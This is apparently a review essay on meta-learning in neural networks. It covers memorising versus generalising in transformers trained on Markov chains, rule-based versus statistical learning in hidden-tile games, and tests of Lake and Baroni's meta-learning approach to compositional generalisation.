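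Adding tasks can make a learner less accurate on the tasks it trains on. *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (2026) increased the number of tasks while keeping the total amount of training data the same, and the gap between errors on training tasks and new tasks narrowed. For a learner that could adjust its internal features, the gap narrowed mainly because performance on new tasks improved. A kernel learner, whose features are fixed, also became less accurate on the training tasks.

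### Two mechanisms for predicting Markov chains

Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, examined how a transformer carries out each strategy internally. Each task was a Markov chain with ten states, in which the probability of the next state depends only on the current one, so a table of 100 probabilities describes the chain. They drew K tables at random and trained a two-layer transformer to predict the next state in sequences of up to 256 states. They then compared its predictions with those of four exact predictors.

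| Strategy | Using counts of single states | Using counts of neighbouring pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Generalising | Forecasts from how often each state has appeared | Forecasts from how often each state has followed the current one |
| Memorising | Identifies the training chain from state counts and looks up its table | Identifies the training chain from pair counts and looks up its table |

Generalising from pairs is the best strategy for new chains. If the current state has occurred 20 times before and state 7 came next 8 times, the generalising predictor gives state 7 a probability of (8 + 1)/(20 + 10) = 0.3, where the extra 1 and 10 come from the prior. Memorising from pairs is better on the training chains, because recognising a known chain takes less evidence than estimating a whole table of transition probabilities. With 128 training chains, the memorising predictor was close to its best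 after about 100 states, but the generalising predictor needed about 10,000 to perform comparably.

Gibson and colleagues tested generalisation on new tables drawn from the same random distribution. A generalising predictor works as well on new chains as on old ones, while a memorising predictor can only combine the tables it has stored, so its forecasts on a new chain stay wrong however long the sequence gets.

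The transformers all began by counting single states. With fewer than about 94 training chains, they then memorised the chains. With more, they switched abruptly to generalising from pairs and could then predict new chains. With enough further training, they memorised the training chains anyway, unless there were more than about 7,000. That figure is extrapolated from how quickly the delay before memorising grew with K. Extrapolating from the share of chains that the transformers memorised gave about 5,000.

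The transformer generalised from pairs using an induction head, a type of circuit already known from language models. The first attention layer copies each state to the next position. The second layer finds the positions where the copied state matches the current state, and averages the original states at those positions. If the current state is 3, the result shows how often each state has followed 3 so far.

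The transformer memorised the chains using a circuit that Gibson and colleagues call a task recognition head. This circuit converts each pair of neighbouring states into a vector and averages the vectors over the sequence. The average, called a task vector, identifies the chain, and a later layer combines it with the current state to produce the stored probabilities. The researchers checked this by taking the task vector from one chain's sequence and inserting it while the transformer processed a sequence from another chain. The transformer's forecasts then followed the first chain's table.

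The threshold at 94 chains arises because the two circuits compete during training. The induction head takes about the same time to form however many chains there are, while memorising takes longer with more chains. The circuit that predicts better early on gains influence over the output and receives larger updates, which holds back the other. In 64 training runs with 94 chains and different random seeds, the transformer either formed an induction head early or still had none after 50,000 steps. Slowing the learning of the induction head roughly doubled the threshold. Speeding up memorising by giving the network each chain's identity raised the threshold about tenfold.

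The upper limit of about 7,000 chains seems to depend on capacity. In a simplified model of the task recognition head, removing one hidden layer from the part that turns task vectors into forecasts cut the limit to a tenth.

The simplified model also showed that a task recognition head can generalise. It predicted new chains almost as well as the best generalising predictor when it was trained on enough chains and its task vector had about 100 numbers or more, enough to hold a full table. When it was trained on few chains, it memorised them even with a vector of that size. Finding a task recognition head in a network therefore doesn't prove that the network is memorising.

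### What shared structure makes possible

A network that has learned what its tasks have in common can need far fewer examples of a new one. Shi, Lai and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Transformers as Cross-Task Learners*, using quadratic functions of five variables, which have 21 coefficients. They trained one transformer on the full range of such functions and another on a narrow family, in which every task was a mixture of the same two quadratics. They did not give the second transformer those two quadratics. A new task from the narrow family has only two unknowns, so a few examples should be enough to determine it.

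With four examples of such a task, the transformer trained on the narrow family had a mean squared error of 0.078. The error was 0.667 for the transformer trained on the full range and 0.677 for ridge regression, which estimated all 21 coefficients from scratch. Ridge regression first got below 0.078 at 20 examples, among the example counts that the researchers tried.

In this theory, the network learns the family of tasks during meta-training and uses the support examples only to identify the new task within that family. The number of training tasks needed grows steeply with the number of dimensions along which tasks can vary. Once there are enough training tasks, the error bound shrinks with the number of support examples at a rate that does not depend on those dimensions.

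More data from the same tasks may not make up for having too few tasks. In *Transformer-Based In-Context Score Operator Learning for Diffusion Models*, Xu, Shen and colleagues (2026) studied models that generate images and other data in the style of a few examples. Their upper bound on the error includes a term proportional to 1/√K, where K is the number of training tasks. Extra data from each task does not reduce this term, and halving it takes four times as many tasks. The actual error may be smaller than the bound.

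Shared structure can also speed up training. In *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning*, Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2026) analysed a simplified one-layer transformer trained on regression tasks from two overlapping groups. For example, tasks in one group might depend on inputs 1 and 2, and tasks in the other on inputs 1 and 3. The network learned the shared part slowly and the rest quickly. Training on the two groups was faster than training on a single group that covered all three inputs.

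### New tasks from the same family

Kwon and colleagues also worked out how far such a network generalises. In the example above, it can handle a task that depends on inputs 2 and 3, a combination absent from training, but not one that depends on input 4. They describe earlier evidence on out-of-distribution tasks as mixed. Several studies found that in-context learning still works under distribution shifts in regression problems, while a more recent one found that it generally succeeds only on language data similar to the training data.

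Every test task in Raventós and colleagues' study is a weighted sum of eight inputs, with coefficients drawn from the same normal distribution as in training. They call these tasks "fundamentally new", though the transformer only had to find new coefficients for a rule whose form never changed. They also note that it is unclear how to divide the text used to train language models into tasks, which makes it hard to say how new a language task is.

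The Markov chains have the same limitation. Each new chain has a new table, but the next state still depends only on the current one. Suppose instead that a sequence repeats the pattern A A B B. The last two states determine the next one, since A A leads to B, A B to B, B B to A and B A to A. But given only the current state, A and B are equally likely to come next. The predictor that does best on new Markov chains would therefore do no better than guessing on this sequence. Testing a transformer on more chains of the original kind would not show whether it could do better.

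## Do meta-learners use the rules that generated their tasks?

Researchers often generate meta-training tasks from a simple rule and then test the model on new tasks from the same generator. A model that does well may have learned the rule itself or only the statistical regularities that the rule produces. One way to distinguish these is to build a second set of tasks with similar statistics but no rule. A model that relies on the rule should do better on the rule-generated tasks than on the second set.

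### A game with hidden tiles

Kumar, Dasgupta and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-Learning of Structured Task Distributions in Humans and Machines*, tried this with a game on a 7 × 7 grid. At the start, one red tile is showing and the rest are covered. Clicking a covered tile reveals it as red or blue, and the player must find all the red tiles while uncovering as few blue ones as possible. Each arrangement of red tiles is one task.

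The researchers generated the arrangements with a small grammar, which starts from the first red tile and builds one of three shapes. A chain is a straight line that grows by one tile at both ends. A tree branches at right angles, and a loop is built from 2 × 2 blocks. After each step, the shape stops growing with probability one half.

Knowing the rule helps a player choose which tiles to try. A player who has worked out that the shape is a chain knows that the other red tiles all lie on one line, extending equally far in both directions from the first tile. If the player had noticed only that red tiles tend to touch, they would also try the tiles above and below the line.

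To make the control boards, which they called the null distribution, Kumar and colleagues trained a small network on boards from the grammar to predict the colour of a hidden tile from the other 48. The network reached about 99% accuracy. The researchers then used Gibbs sampling to produce each null board. They started with a random board, hid one tile at a time and recoloured it using the network's probabilities, making twenty passes over the grid.

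The two kinds of board did not differ significantly in the number of red tiles, or in how often neighbouring tiles or groups of three had the same colour. These counts can match even when the shapes differ. For example, five red tiles in a straight line and five in an L shape both have four pairs of red neighbours and, away from the edges of the grid, 12 places where red meets blue.

The agent was a recurrent network that learned from rewards. It gained a point for each red tile, lost one for each blue tile and got ten for the last red tile. Kumar and colleagues trained one version on a million games with grammar boards and another on null boards, and tested each on new boards of its own kind. They also recruited 50 people, half for each kind of board, who each played 24 games without training.

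People did better on the grammar boards than on the null boards, uncovering fewer blue tiles, while the agents did better on the null boards. But people beat the agents on both, and the agents did worse than a simple heuristic that clicks at random next to a known red tile. The researchers therefore gave the agent a convolutional layer, which processes small neighbourhoods of tiles. The new agent beat the heuristic and beat people on the null boards, but people still beat it on the grammar boards. This kind of reversal, which psychologists call a double dissociation, rules out the explanation that people are simply better at the game.

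Two further results suggest that people used the rules. On grammar boards, people's clicks hit red tiles more often in the second half of a game than in the first, as expected if they first identified the shape and then followed it, while the agents' clicks hit them less often. Some null boards happened to be ones the grammar could have produced, and people did better on those than on other null boards, but the agents did not.

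### Eight rules and their metamers

Kumar, Dasgupta and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Abstraction from Statistical Pattern Matching in Human and Machine Learning*, repeated the experiment with eight separate rules and 800 people. They called the control boards "metamers", a term from colour vision for lights that look the same but have different spectra. Each rule had its own metamers, which matched the simple statistics of that rule's boards, with exceptions for the pyramid and symmetry rules.

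The researchers scored players by comparing the number of blue tiles they uncovered with the number the same heuristic uncovered. Across all eight rules, people did better on rule boards than on metamers, a difference of 13.8 standard errors. The recurrent agents did better on metamers, by 4.9 standard errors. People beat the agents on the rule boards by 13.2 standard errors. The agents beat people on the metamers for seven of the eight rules, but they did badly enough on the "cross" metamers that the overall difference was not significant.

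Three other architectures, including a transformer, also did better on metamers overall. But the results for individual rules in the 2022 preprint by Kumar and colleagues are less consistent. The table shows which boards each kind of player did better on.

| Rule for the red tiles | People | Recurrent agent | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy: a 3 × 3 pattern appears twice | Rule | Metamer | Metamer |
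| Symmetry: one side mirrors the other | No clear difference | Metamer | Metamer |
| Rectangle | Rule | Rule | Metamer |
| Connected: a closed loop | Rule | Metamer | Rule |
| Tree | Rule | No clear difference | Rule |
| Pyramid | Rule | Metamer | Metamer |
| Cross | Rule | Rule | Metamer |
| Zigzag | Rule | No clear difference | Metamer |

The two agents had opposite results for rectangles, crosses and closed loops, so none of these rules is easy or hard for neural networks in general. These differences also mean that the average depends on which rules the researchers chose.

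For some rules, an agent trained only on rule boards did at least as well on the metamers, which it had never seen, as on new boards from its own rule. An agent trained on all eight rules did at least as well on the metamers for seven of those rules. The researchers also looked at single moves on half-finished boards. On a symmetrical board, the agent tended to click a tile that had to be blue by symmetry, while most people clicked one that had to be red. These examples come from rules where the agents had done especially badly, so they illustrate the difference but don't show how common such mistakes are.

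### What a matched control can show

The comparison shows which kind of structure helps a learner, but not how the learner computes its moves. A 7 × 7 grid contains only 126 straight lines of three, five or seven tiles. A program could store them all and cross out those that conflict with the tiles uncovered so far. It would do well on chains and badly on null boards, like a player who applies the rule.

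Doing better on the control boards is also ambiguous, because a neural network made them. They break the rule because the network's probabilities are imperfect, particularly on the random boards where the procedure starts. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that the network may have given the boards statistics that are easy for other networks to learn, and that people already know what a rectangle is. Each group may therefore have done better on the boards that suited its background. That would still be a difference in inductive bias, but it would not show that networks in general avoid rules.

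The variety of training tasks might also matter. There are only 784 possible rectangles on the grid, and training on too few different tasks can encourage memorising. If the metamers were more varied, agents trained on them may have generalised better for that reason alone. However, this wouldn't explain why some agents trained only on rule boards did better on metamers.

### Training agents on descriptions and programs

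Kumar, Correa and colleagues (2022), in *Using natural language and program abstractions to instill human inductive biases*, tried to make an agent's preferences more like people's. They got their 4 × 4 boards from people instead of a grammar. A participant saw a board with one tile hidden and guessed its colour, assuming that a very simple rule had generated the board. The next participant saw the completed board with a different tile hidden, and so on. The boards that came up most often reflect the patterns people expect. A network trained on these boards then generated control boards, as in the earlier studies.

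An agent trained only on the boards from people still did better on the control boards. Binz and colleagues call this astonishing, since one would expect an agent to do best on the kind of board it trained on.

The researchers then collected 9 to 12 written descriptions of each of the 500 most common boards. A language model converted each description into a list of 768 numbers representing its meaning. While the agent played, it also had to predict these numbers for the hidden board. Its training loss was:

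total loss = game loss + c × prediction error

where c sets the weight of the extra task. The researchers compared human descriptions with several other prediction targets. One was synthetic text that listed the position of every red tile. Others came from DreamCoder, a system that searches for short programs, which here drew the boards by moving a pen. In one version, DreamCoder could use only basic commands such as "move" and "left". In another, it could save useful sequences as new commands, a process called library learning.

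| What the agent also had to predict | Boards it did better on |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Control boards |
| The board itself | No significant difference |
| List of red tiles | Control boards |
| Human descriptions | Boards from people |
| Programs using basic commands | No significant difference |
| Programs using a learned library | Boards from people |

Human descriptions improved the agent's play on boards from people and made it worse on control boards. A general improvement would have helped on both, so the extra task had changed the agent's biases. Kumar and colleagues attribute the change to abstraction. People used concepts such as "U shape" to describe a board briefly, much as a learned library shortens programs. Boards with short human descriptions also tended to have short library-based programs.

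This is good evidence that descriptions can make an agent's preferences more human-like, but weaker evidence that the agent uses rules. No one wrote down a rule for these boards, and an agent could do well on them by expecting the shapes people commonly produce.

### Same or different

Meta-learning has had more success with a rule that stays the same while its examples change. In *Convolutional Neural Networks Can (Meta-)Learn the Same-Different Relation*, Gupta, Rane and colleagues (2025) tested whether networks could tell if two shapes in a picture were the same. They used ten types of picture, with shapes such as arrows, regular polygons and irregular polygons. Earlier convolutional networks had often learned to do this for familiar types of shape but failed on new ones.

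Gupta and colleagues kept the architecture and training data the same and changed only the training method. After ordinary training on all ten types, networks with two, four or six convolutional layers scored close to the 50% expected from guessing, with a few exceptions, such as the two-layer network's 99% on "scrambled" shapes. With MAML, the method that looks for good starting weights, the six-layer network was almost perfect on new pictures of all ten types. The two-layer network still scored close to 50% on most types, so changing the training method was not enough by itself.

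The researchers then left one type of shape out of meta-training and tested the six-layer network on that type. Accuracy was about 95% for all types except arrows, lines and scrambled shapes. Even on lines, the worst type, the network did better than chance, whereas much larger networks had performed at chance in an earlier study.

Gupta and colleagues suggest that MAML favours abstraction because what the network learns from one set of pictures must help with another, and details such as a shape's angles rarely help with both. The result is strong evidence that what the network learned extends beyond the shapes it trained on, but the lower accuracy on three types suggests that it still depended partly on the kind of shape. The rule also stayed the same throughout, so the experiment doesn't test whether the network can infer a new rule from a few examples.

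### Architecture and starting weights

After the first tile experiment, Kumar and colleagues argued that architecture still plays a crucial role in what a meta-learner acquires. *Teasing Apart Architecture and Initial Weights as Sources of Inductive Bias* (2025) compares the role of architecture with that of a network's starting weights, using 430 models across four architectures and three kinds of task. Meta-learning the starting weights reduced the differences between architectures. So if an architecture learns a task badly from random weights, the weights may be part of the problem.

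Even with better starting weights, all four architectures did badly on tasks far from those in meta-training. In modular arithmetic, which uses the remainder after dividing by a fixed number, meta-training covered divisors from 1 to 20 and the test used divisors from 21 to 40. The procedure for finding a remainder is the same for 23 as for 7, so a network that had learned it should have done well on the new divisors too.

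### Newer models

The agents in the tile experiments were small networks trained from scratch, so they are weak evidence about current models. In *Meta-learning as a principle for human-like visual representations*, Demircan, Binz and colleagues (2026) meta-trained a transformer on thousands of tasks, each based on a concept such as "fabric items" or "small animals". The transformer received image features from modern vision models. For comparison, they trained another model on the same tasks but gave it a separate output for each task, so it never had to work out the task from examples.

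In most comparisons, the features from meta-learning predicted people's choices better than those from the other model, including choices people made while learning a hidden rule, such as whether objects belonged in a kitchen. The match with people was usually worse when the meta-learning tasks were based on textures and parts of objects, or on features that mixed several concepts. Demircan and colleagues measured how closely the features fitted human behaviour, but a good fit does not show that the transformer applies the same rules as people. They also did not include a matched set of tasks without rules.

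In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) tested large language models on problems resembling invented languages, in which familiar word patterns often point to the wrong answer. The models varied in accuracy, but their answers moved systematically towards what the new rules required. Zimmerman and colleagues conclude that the models cannot be relying only on superficial patterns. The results support this conclusion for the patterns that would have led to wrong answers, but without a matched control, other regularities could still have helped the models.

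## Can meta-learning teach a network to apply and combine new grammar rules?

Each board in the tile games followed a single rule, but a speaker of a language can apply one rule to the result of another. A child who learns the word "skip" can soon understand "skip backwards" and "skip around a cone twice". Researchers call this compositional generalisation and have argued since the 1980s about whether neural networks can do it.

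### Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge

People who understand the sentence "John loves the girl" also understand "the girl loves John". Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988), in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, called this property systematicity. Someone who learned English by memorising a phrase book could know one of these sentences without the other, but real speakers don't have such gaps. Fodor and Pylyshyn proposed that the mind builds both sentences from the same parts in the same way, so a mind that can build one can build the other. They argued that thoughts must have parts for the same reason.

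The neural networks of the time, known as connectionist models, offered no such explanation. Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that these networks link whole states according to how often they have occurred together, and that any collection of links is a possible network. One network might infer "John went to the store" from "John and Mary went to the store", but not from the same sentence with three names in it. Another might make the inference only from sentences it learned on a Tuesday. No known mind works like this, and a theory that allows such minds doesn't explain why we never find them.

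Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that a network could behave systematically by running a symbolic program, but argued that the program would then explain the behaviour and the network would be only its hardware. *From Frege to chatGPT* describes their challenge as a dilemma, in which networks either fail to match human behaviour or match it by implementing a symbolic system. Experiments can test the first possibility by comparing people and networks on tasks that require new combinations.

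The second is harder to test. Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, imagine a language with only four sentences: aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb. A speaker who memorised all four would never make a mistake, but memorising does not explain why every speaker knows all four and nobody knows just three. *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* (2025) similarly notes that Fodor and Pylyshyn treated compositionality as a property of mental representations. On this view, correct answers alone cannot establish compositionality.

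### One episode of training

In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, Lake and Baroni (2023) tried to teach a standard transformer, with no symbolic machinery, to behave systematically through practice. They call this meta-learning for compositionality (MLC). Each task, or episode, is a small invented language that translates words into rows of coloured circles. The table shows one version of the language they used to compare the network with people. They shuffled the words and colours between participants.

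| Word | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| dax, wif, lug, zup | Each stands for one colour | dax → RED |
| fep | Repeats the colour before it three times | dax fep → RED RED RED |
| blicket | Puts the colour after it between two copies of the colour before it | wif blicket dax → GREEN RED GREEN |
| kiki | Swaps whatever comes before it with whatever comes after it | dax kiki lug → BLUE RED |

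The functions can combine. To translate "wif blicket dax kiki lug", a learner first works out "wif blicket dax", which gives GREEN RED GREEN. "Lug" gives BLUE, and "kiki" swaps the two parts, so the answer is BLUE GREEN RED GREEN.

The learner is not given these definitions. It receives 14 support examples, each a string of words with its colours, and must translate 10 new strings. One colour word, "zup" in this version, appears only by itself in the examples, but the new strings combine it with the functions. A learner that has inferred what "fep" does can translate "zup fep" even though no example contains that phrase.

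Meta-training used 100,000 episodes, each with its own randomly generated language of four colour words and three functions. The network received a query and all the support examples as one string and had to produce the colours. During meta-training, it also had to reproduce the support examples, which Lake and Baroni found important for success. The same word could mean a colour in one episode and a function in the next, so the network had to infer its meaning from the examples. After meta-training, the weights stayed fixed, and the network learned each test language in context.

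### The comparison with people

Lake and Baroni tested 25 people on the language in the table. The participants, who had no practice with similar languages, answered 80.7% of the queries correctly. Some mistakes followed a pattern, such as giving exactly one colour for each word, as if "fep" were a colour too.

The best of ten trained networks got every query right when it gave its most probable answer. When the researchers instead sampled answers according to the network's probabilities, 82.4% were correct. On queries with longer outputs than any support example, the network got 77.8% right and people got 72.5%. An ordinary transformer trained only on the 14 examples got none of the queries right in any of ten runs. Lake and Baroni concluded that they had successfully addressed Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge.

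The similarity between 82.4% and 80.7% is limited evidence because the researchers replaced a fifth of the correct answers in meta-training with typical human mistakes, a share they chose to match people's accuracy. The comparison also doesn't favour the network over a rule-based account, since a symbolic model that had the true grammar and made the same kinds of mistakes predicted people's answers about equally well. The network's ability to learn an unfamiliar language from 14 examples is the stronger result.

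Lake and Baroni also tested MLC on SCAN, a benchmark in which a model translates commands such as "walk twice" into actions. In one test, the training data contain "jump" only by itself, and the model must translate commands such as "jump around right twice". MLC reduced the error rate on this test from 99.27% to 0.22%. On the test that requires longer outputs than those in training, it got every command wrong.

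Lake and Baroni therefore specified that MLC succeeds when a new episode resembles the training episodes, even if the new episode's queries differ from its support examples. For example, "zup fep" is new within its episode, but meta-training contained many episodes in which the network had to apply a familiar kind of function to a new word. They did not expect a standard network to handle kinds of episodes it had never practised.

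In earlier work, *Challenges of Acquiring Compositional Inductive Biases via Meta-Learning*, Mitchell, Finn and Manning (2021) tried several ways of building meta-training tasks to teach a network to solve SCAN. They found that the results of existing approaches depended heavily on the choice of training tasks and support examples. This suggests that such networks fit the distribution of tasks they practise on rather than acquiring a general preference for combining rules.

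### Three levels of evidence

Willkomm, Woydt and colleagues (2026), in *Recombination without composition leads to systematic limits of meta-learned neural networks*, re-examined MLC by distinguishing three levels of evidence that a model has learned the rules:

- Benchmark evidence is accuracy on new episodes produced in the same way as the training episodes.
- Behavioural evidence comes from changing the structure of the queries or rules in controlled ways and checking whether the model still applies the rules it was shown.
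- Grammar-level evidence requires recovering an explicit grammar from the model's internal computations and showing that it accounts for the model's answers.

The researchers worked on the first two levels. They trained an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, and their own copy of Lake and Baroni's transformer. They also tested three networks that Lake and Baroni had released.

On the benchmark, the copied transformer answered 95.2% of 2,000 new queries correctly, and the LSTM answered 87.8%. The queries came from 200 validation episodes, each with a grammar absent from training. But Willkomm and colleagues also compared only the forms of each grammar's three functions, ignoring the words and colours, and found that 178 of the 200 grammars used a combination of forms that had already occurred in training. Another 21 combined familiar forms in a new way, and only one contained a new form. The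 benchmark therefore mostly tests whether a network can attach new words to familiar structures.

Accuracy also varied widely between queries. The transformer got more than 99% right when no function was involved, but only 74.0% when the outermost function took a string of any length on each side, as "kiki" does. In one of the hardest episodes, it often treated the word for "twice" as "thrice", although the support examples included a correct use of "twice".

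Giving the network more examples could make it answer fewer queries correctly. The transformer was trained with 14 support examples per episode, and it answered about 90% of queries correctly when given 14 examples from newly generated languages. With 40 examples, it answered only 2% correctly. A learner that inferred rules from the examples should do at least as well with more of them. However, the extra examples also made the input longer than any in training, so the transformer could have failed because of the input's length and not because it couldn't infer rules.

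### Longer inputs and unfamiliar rules

Willkomm and colleagues then varied the length of the queries. As queries grew from two words to eight, all within the range used in training, the transformer's accuracy fell from 98.4% to 64.5% and the LSTM's from 98.5% to 10.5%. Both could still reproduce the support examples almost perfectly. Accuracy also fell with query length when the researchers kept the grammar and support examples the same.

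Part of this decline is unrelated to functions. When the query was a string of eight colour words, with several different colours and no functions, the transformer got only 64.0% right, compared with 98.8% when the string repeated a single colour word eight times. Translating colour words from left to right is the one rule that stays the same in every training episode, yet the network did not apply it reliably to longer strings.

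The transformer's accuracy also depended on how the words were divided between the two sides of a function. On seven-word inputs with a function that swaps its two sides, such as "kiki", it got 74–78% right when one side was a single word, but only 36–51% when both sides had several words.

The training episodes had at most eight words in an input and eight colours in an answer, and performance collapsed beyond those limits. With nine-word inputs, the transformer's accuracy was 16.3%, even though the right answers had no more than eight colours. When an answer needed more than eight colours, the transformer almost always stopped after the eighth.

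In every training episode, a function word came directly after its first argument, used all its arguments and produced at least two colours. Willkomm and colleagues next tested functions that broke one or more of these regularities, demonstrating each new function in the support examples. The table shows the transformer's results for functions that take single words as arguments.

| Function | Support examples reproduced | New queries correct |
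|---|---|---|
| Familiar two-argument function | 100% | 95% |
| Familiar parts in a pairing absent from training | 100% | 95% |
| Function word placed before its one argument | 91% | 45% |
| Function with three arguments | 100% | 34% |
| Function that ignores its second argument and repeats the first | 100% | 31% |
| Function word placed before its two arguments | 69% | 13% |
| Function that returns its one argument unchanged | 38% | 6% |

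The network succeeds on the unseen pairings in the second row because it can reuse parts it has practised. The functions in this row produce seven colours from two arguments. In training, the same output patterns occurred only with functions that also accept longer strings as arguments. But outputs could have at most eight colours, so those functions nearly always received single words too, and their examples looked the same. As Willkomm and colleagues acknowledge, only the hidden grammar was new. The row therefore shows that the network can handle a new grammar whose examples look familiar, which is a weaker result than learning a new kind of rule.

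The transformer could not reliably reproduce the examples of the last two functions in the table, so its mistakes on new queries for those functions may come from misreading the examples. For the function with three arguments, it reproduced every example but still got two-thirds of the new queries wrong, so those mistakes probably have another cause. Results also varied between networks. One of Lake and Baroni's networks, trained without the human-like mistakes, got 66% of queries right for the function that ignores its second argument.

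In another test, a colour word stood for two colours, so that "dax" meant BLUE YELLOW. The support examples never showed "dax" alone, but its meaning could be worked out from longer phrases that contained it. The transformer reproduced all 14 support examples correctly in 328 of 1,000 such episodes. In all 328, it translated the word on its own as a single colour, which had been correct for every colour word in training.

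Willkomm and colleagues describe this behaviour as recombination without rule abstraction. A network that recombines can put new words into a structure it has practised, while one that has abstracted the rule can also apply it to structures it has not practised, because the rule determines the answer there too. Both do well on a benchmark that repeats the training structures.

### Two rules that work apart but not together

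Lake and Baroni's condition does not cover unfamiliar rules, so failures on them are not surprising. Willkomm and colleagues therefore also tested combinations of familiar rules, using two functions, f and g. f swaps the parts on either side of it, and g leaves them in order. If a, b, c and d stand for four colour words and their colours, "a f b" gives b a, and "a g b" gives a b.

A string that contains both functions is ambiguous until the learner knows which one to apply first, just as 2 + 3 × 4 is ambiguous to someone who doesn't know that multiplication comes first. The learner can infer the order from the support examples. If "a f b g c" gives b c a, then g comes first, because applying f first would give b a c.

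With g first, the query "a f b g c f d" takes three steps:

1. "b g c" gives b c.
2. The first f swaps a with b c, giving b c a.
3. The second f swaps b c a with d, giving d b c a.

The researchers gave the transformer two parts of this problem as separate queries. It answered the inner part, "a f b g c", correctly in 100% of cases. For the outer part, the researchers filled in the inner answer to give "b c a f d", and the transformer was correct in 98.8% of cases. Across 5,000 queries of the full form, which the researchers call fgf, it never gave the right answer.

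In 80.5% of cases, the transformer completely reversed the colours, giving d c b a. That would be correct if the middle function were f instead of g. It answered "a f b f c f d" perfectly, so the length of the query and the number of functions do not explain the failure. It also reproduced every support example, and the researchers checked that every permitted grammar that fitted the examples gave the same answer to the query.

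The result was similar for the mirror-image problem, gfg with f applied first. The transformer got both parts right every time but the whole right in 2.6% of cases. Lake and Baroni's three released networks showed the same pattern, including the one trained without human-like mistakes. That network's most common answer to the fgf query was b a d c, which would be correct if f were applied before g. Yet it had applied the functions in the right order when a query contained only one of each.

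The networks may still have some ability to combine functions. When the support examples included a combination such as "a f b g c", the copied transformer answered 89.9–100% of new queries of that form correctly. On the remaining mixtures of three functions, its accuracy ranged from 26.1% to 98.8%.

The results for the parts also suggest that much of the difficulty comes from doing all the steps at once. A program that fed the network's answer for the inner part back into the network as the start of the outer part would have got almost 99% of the fgf queries right. But whoever wrote the program would have had to know where to split the query, which is part of what a learner of the grammar needs to work out.

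### Small changes to the original test

Goodale and Mascarenhas found failures even in the language Lake and Baroni used with people. They tested the released network trained without human-like mistakes, because it was the most accurate. They kept the support examples and generated 100 new queries, trying each with every assignment of words to colours. The network answered 51 queries correctly under every assignment and 25 under none.

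The network could translate "zup blicket zup kiki zup fep", a query from the original test that uses the words in the table above, but it often failed when "dax" replaced the first "zup". If "zup" is yellow, the right answer to the changed query is YELLOW YELLOW YELLOW RED YELLOW RED. The network gave the right answer in 46% of cases, or 64% when the researchers shuffled the order of the support examples. Also counting answers that would be correct if the words were grouped differently raises the figures to 70% and 86%.

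The choice of colour also affected accuracy, although it is irrelevant to the rules. With the support examples in their original order, accuracy on this query was 62% when the word that appeared only on its own meant green and 16% when it meant yellow.

Goodale and Mascarenhas then replaced the "three" in "repeat three times" with other numbers. The network could learn to repeat a colour two to eight times, the range it was trained on, though its accuracy fell as the number rose. It could not learn to repeat a colour nine times or to give it just once. Outside the training range, it failed even when the query was one of the support examples and it only had to copy the answer from its input.

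The experiments by Willkomm and colleagues help to explain these results. A network that stops after eight colours cannot produce nine, even by copying. Networks fail to give a colour just once for a different reason, which is that no function in training had produced a single colour. When Willkomm and colleagues demonstrated such a function, the transformers nearly always gave the colour twice. Willkomm and colleagues also found no fall in accuracy between two and eight repetitions when a query applied just one function to one or two words. The gradual fall that Goodale and Mascarenhas saw may therefore come from their longer queries, which combined several functions.

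The limits of the training range do not explain every failure. Goodale and Mascarenhas trained a new network on functions that produced fewer or more than four colours, but none that produced exactly four. It could not reliably learn to repeat a colour four times. Another network, trained on equal numbers of functions of every length from two to eight, struggled to generalise at all. A learner that represented repetition as a rule with a number in it should have handled both changes.

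### How much the failures count against MLC

Lake and Baroni had predicted some of these failures. Nine-colour outputs and functions with three arguments fall outside the training episodes, and their paper says that MLC should not be expected to handle them. This limit applies less clearly to the fgf result, because the network had practised with both kinds of function and with queries of that length. A defender of MLC could reply that fewer than a quarter of the training queries applied more than one function, and that a network can have a low average loss while making large errors on rare cases. But rarity alone is not enough to cause failure, since the transformer was over 93% accurate on single functions that produced eight colours, which made up a tiny share of its training.

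Nobody knows how people would do on the new tests. Lake and Baroni claimed that their network was as systematic as people, who got about a fifth of the original queries wrong. If people also found fgf queries very difficult, the network's failure would not count against that claim. Goodale and Mascarenhas strongly suspect that people would do better, and they expect people to have no trouble with a missing number of repetitions. They argue that it is up to supporters of MLC to run these tests. The experiment would be easy to run, since the original took participants about 23 minutes.

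More varied meta-training might help too. The 100,000 training grammars contained only 23,197 different combinations of function forms, and Raventós and colleagues showed in regression experiments that transformers can change from memorising tasks to generalising when the number of tasks increases. A larger network might also help. Doubling the transformer's width added only 2.1 percentage points on the benchmark, but Willkomm and colleagues did not test the wider network on fgf. In Lake and Baroni's supplementary experiments, GPT-4, which is now outdated, reached 58% on the task they gave people.

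Willkomm and colleagues doubt that more practice would solve the problem. Adding fgf queries to meta-training would let the network practise one more structure, whereas a learner that knew the rules could work out the answer from f and g. They cite related evidence from visual puzzles, where removing two-step combinations from meta-training cut accuracy on three-step problems from 87% to 21%. One could test their view by training the network on many mixtures of functions while keeping some combinations back. Success on the combinations kept back would suggest that the failure on fgf came from narrow training, while failure would suggest that more practice helps only with the combinations practised.

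Even success on that test would not satisfy Goodale and Mascarenhas, who object that Lake and Baroni do not explain why their training should guarantee systematic behaviour. Lake and Baroni offer a partial explanation by suggesting that children may become systematic through practice, although they do not think children learn from thousands of invented grammars. This explanation relies on a learner's history, whereas Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted one based on how the mind represents sentences. For a trained network, such an explanation would require the grammar-level evidence that Willkomm and colleagues describe, but researchers have so far identified circuits only for individual tasks, such as applying a single function.

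## Is it better to infer a program first or to predict the answer directly?

The transformers in the grammar experiments did not output their rules, so researchers had to infer from their mistakes what they had learned. Another design has a network write the rule as a computer program. Running the program can carry out long combinations of steps, which those transformers failed at. For example, a program that defines the functions f and g correctly can apply them in any order.

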